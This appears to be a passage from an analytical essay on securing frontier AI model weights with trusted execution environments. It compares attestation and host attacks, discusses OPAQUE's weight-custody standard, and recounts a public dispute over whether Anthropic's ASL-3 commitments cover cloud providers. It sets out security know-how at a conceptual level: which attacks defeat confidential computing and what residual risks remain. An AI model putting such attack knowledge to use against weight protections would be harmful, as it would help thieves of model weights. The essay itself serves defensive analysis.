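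Unmeasured settings, replayed reports and old firmware can all defeat the key service's attestation check, but software can fix each problem. A report signed with a stolen key is harder to deal with because it passes every cryptographic test. The owner therefore needs a list of approved processors and a way to tell if someone has opened one.

Finally, the service releases the key unless the request comes from a retired image with a known flaw. After release, the owner depends on the running server to protect the weights. Withdrawing approval doesn't erase weights already in memory or stop a host that can run commands inside the TEE.

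### The failures compared

The table rates the failures for a server that runs a large model on GPUs. "Correct behaviour" means the server runs the intended model with the intended limits.

| Failure | What it threatens | Power the host needs | Defence | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | All three, if a bad value lets the host take over the guest | Control of the hypervisor or virtual devices | Check every length and address; remove unused drivers | Unknown bugs in large drivers |
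| Leakage | Mainly user data | Control of host software, or a view of the network | Padding, hidden table lookups, ciphertext hiding | Lengths and timing |
| Rollback | Correct behaviour; also weights and user data if an old release is vulnerable | Control of storage or of which image starts | Fixed hashes, trusted counters, no keys for old releases | Servers that already have a key |
| Unmeasured inputs | All three | Control of the orchestrator or hypervisor | Measure each input or check it strictly; block outside commands | Mistakes in the code that checks |
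| Attack on processor memory | All three | Access to the machine and control of its kernel | Guards, seals and inspections | An adversary who controls the building |
| Forged attestation | Weights, and data from users who trust the report | A key stolen from one accepted machine | List of approved processors, with fast removal | Thefts that nobody has noticed |
| Flaws in the TCB | All three | A way to reach the flawed code, sometimes only a prompt | Small image, review, fast updates | Flaws that only the attacker knows |

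Most of the software failures have good defences, and an owner who applies them carefully leaves the host far fewer ways to attack. Defences against memory attacks and forged attestation depend instead on staff and physical security.

Distillation is missing from the table because it needs no power over the host at all.

### When AI finds the flaws

AI has greatly sped up the discovery of software flaws. This makes a large TCB more dangerous, since one serious flaw in the guest kernel, the GPU drivers or the serving software may be enough to expose the weights.

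This also makes RAND's security levels (SLs) less distinct. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts the security of leading AI companies at about SL3 and says recent models may rival some of the most sophisticated attackers. RAND expected states, not criminals, to have many previously unknown flaws to exploit. If a criminal group can now use a model to find them, a system built to SL3 may no longer stop that group.

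Updates help only if the owner also withdraws the old version. RAND's SL3 requires a production system to install a critical update within seven days. Meta's approvals for virtual-machine images lasted three weeks in 2025. If expiry were the only safeguard, a host could keep starting a vulnerable image for two weeks after RAND's deadline. Meta now publishes a revocation list, and a model owner can revoke an image more simply by removing its measurement from the owner's key service.

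Defenders can use the same tools to search an image for flaws before they approve it. An attacker can search it too if the image is public, which outside review usually requires. A small image helps the defender more, since the owner has a realistic chance of fixing everything the tools find.

### Three places to run a model

In its own data centre, a developer both owns the weights and hosts them. A TEE is still useful there because an intruder or a dishonest administrator may control part of the network without having physical access to the machines. The developer can provide most of the physical protection that the chips lack, because it hires the guards, buys the hardware and can inspect that hardware. It can also have separate teams run the key service and the monitoring. The main danger is a group of insiders who control several of these defences at once.

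Renting cloud servers brings in a company that the developer can't fully inspect. TEEs defend well here against the cloud's other customers and reasonably well against intruders, but against the cloud company itself, their protection depends on trusting what it says about who can open a server. Protection also depends on the chip. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a newsletter article by elsiejang1, reports that Anthropic runs its models on Google's TPUs, Amazon's chips and NVIDIA GPUs, and that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. Moving a model between clouds can therefore greatly change its protection.

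Cohere's commercial service Model Vault Encrypted runs AI models in a confidential virtual machine with an attested NVIDIA GPU. Cohere's *Security Model* says that neither Cohere nor the cloud company can read a customer's prompts or the answers, but it makes no such claim about the weights. The service's TCB includes closed firmware from the hardware and cloud companies, which outsiders can identify but not audit.

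Cohere lists side channels, traffic patterns, outages and attacks that need "deep physical access" as remaining risks. That last phrase makes physical attacks sound harder than they are, since TEE.fail did not involve opening a chip. The service is good evidence of a market for private prompts, but it provides little evidence about whether a developer would trust the same machines with its weights.

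When a frontier model runs on a customer's premises, the likely thief controls the machine, the building and the network. Demand for such installations is still growing. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that some customers insist on running frontier models on infrastructure they control.

The standard in that article is the Weight Custody Manifest, from the confidential computing company OPAQUE. The owner signs a list of conditions, and a key broker releases the key only to a machine whose attestation meets them. The broker sends a single-use challenge, checks the certificates and their revocation status, and encrypts the key for that launch. The owner can later withdraw access.

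OPAQUE reports that it has tested the exchange on real hardware, using an H100 GPU and servers with AMD and Intel processors in two public clouds. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence because it runs the broker and the model server's logic in one ordinary program, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 public tests pass, but they also use synthetic certificates and skip the GPU's cryptographic checks. The tests are evidence that the code follows its own rules, but they don't establish whether real hardware would protect a secret.

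As Pogorelec notes, the broker can't detect a stolen signing key. The manifest therefore improves the checking of conditions, which already worked fairly well, but doesn't fix the physical weakness. That weakness matters most on a customer's premises, the setting the standard is for. Until the hardware improves, an owner should probably limit installations there to models whose theft it could tolerate, such as older or smaller ones.

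Wherever the model runs, a customer may also want to know that the host has not swapped it for another. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights, and now signs all its internal token traffic. It also says it plans to run inference in isolated environments soon.

### Did Anthropic promise to keep its cloud providers out?

Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), led to a public argument about the cloud setting. The policy defined a set of protections called the ASL-3 Security Standard. Claude Opus 4 was the first model released under ASL-3, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Under the standard, Anthropic promised strong protection against most attackers, including "corporate espionage teams".

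In November 2025, Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking this promise:

1. The promise covers espionage teams at any company, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
2. These three companies run Claude in many of their ordinary data centres.
3. A senior executive at one of them could give such a team almost unlimited physical access to the servers.
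4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty. The measures that Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend against this are mostly not standard practice in data centres.

Habryka did not call Anthropic's choice especially reckless. The post's discussion gives about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year.

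Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the ASL-3 protections applied to every cloud deployment and that he could not discuss particular partners. In a second reply, Anthropic called the scenario out of scope. The company doubted that these companies have teams for stealing from partners, and said the main concern at this capability level was terrorists acting alone or in small groups.

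The disagreement was over who counts as an "insider". According to Anthropic's (2026) version history, a May 2025 change removed "sophisticated insiders" from the standard's scope, whereas the earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The policy defined sophisticated insiders as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Taken literally, this could include a cloud company's staff. Habryka objected that readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own people, and that the broad reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise instead of 50 to 100.

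The second Anthropic commenter later narrowed the claim, saying the exclusion was meant to cover only people authorised to access the weights. A partner's employee who could reach the machines but lacked that authorisation was still in scope, and the commenter's impression was that Anthropic was well protected against such people. Another participant pointed to the limits that Amazon's Nitro System places on its operators.

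Habryka's reading of the policy seems better, since the list of attackers names "internal employees" separately from corporate espionage teams. The fourth step of the argument is less certain because, although it is very plausible for a server without a TEE, nobody has published a test on the machines that run Claude. An outside review of Nitro's design is useful evidence about what ordinary operators can do, but weaker evidence about what a company can do if its executives decide to change the design.

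Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The old version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund. Habryka, quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*, called the old policy "obviously unworkable".

The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For models that could replace rare weapons experts or automate AI research, it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", but says it can't commit to this unilaterally. So it still matters what ASL-3 covers at a cloud company.

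For models that automate research, the recommendation does not require developers bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime to treat one another as threats to their weights. Google hosts Claude and competes with it, so if Google joined such a regime, Anthropic could meet the recommendation without protecting its weights from Google.
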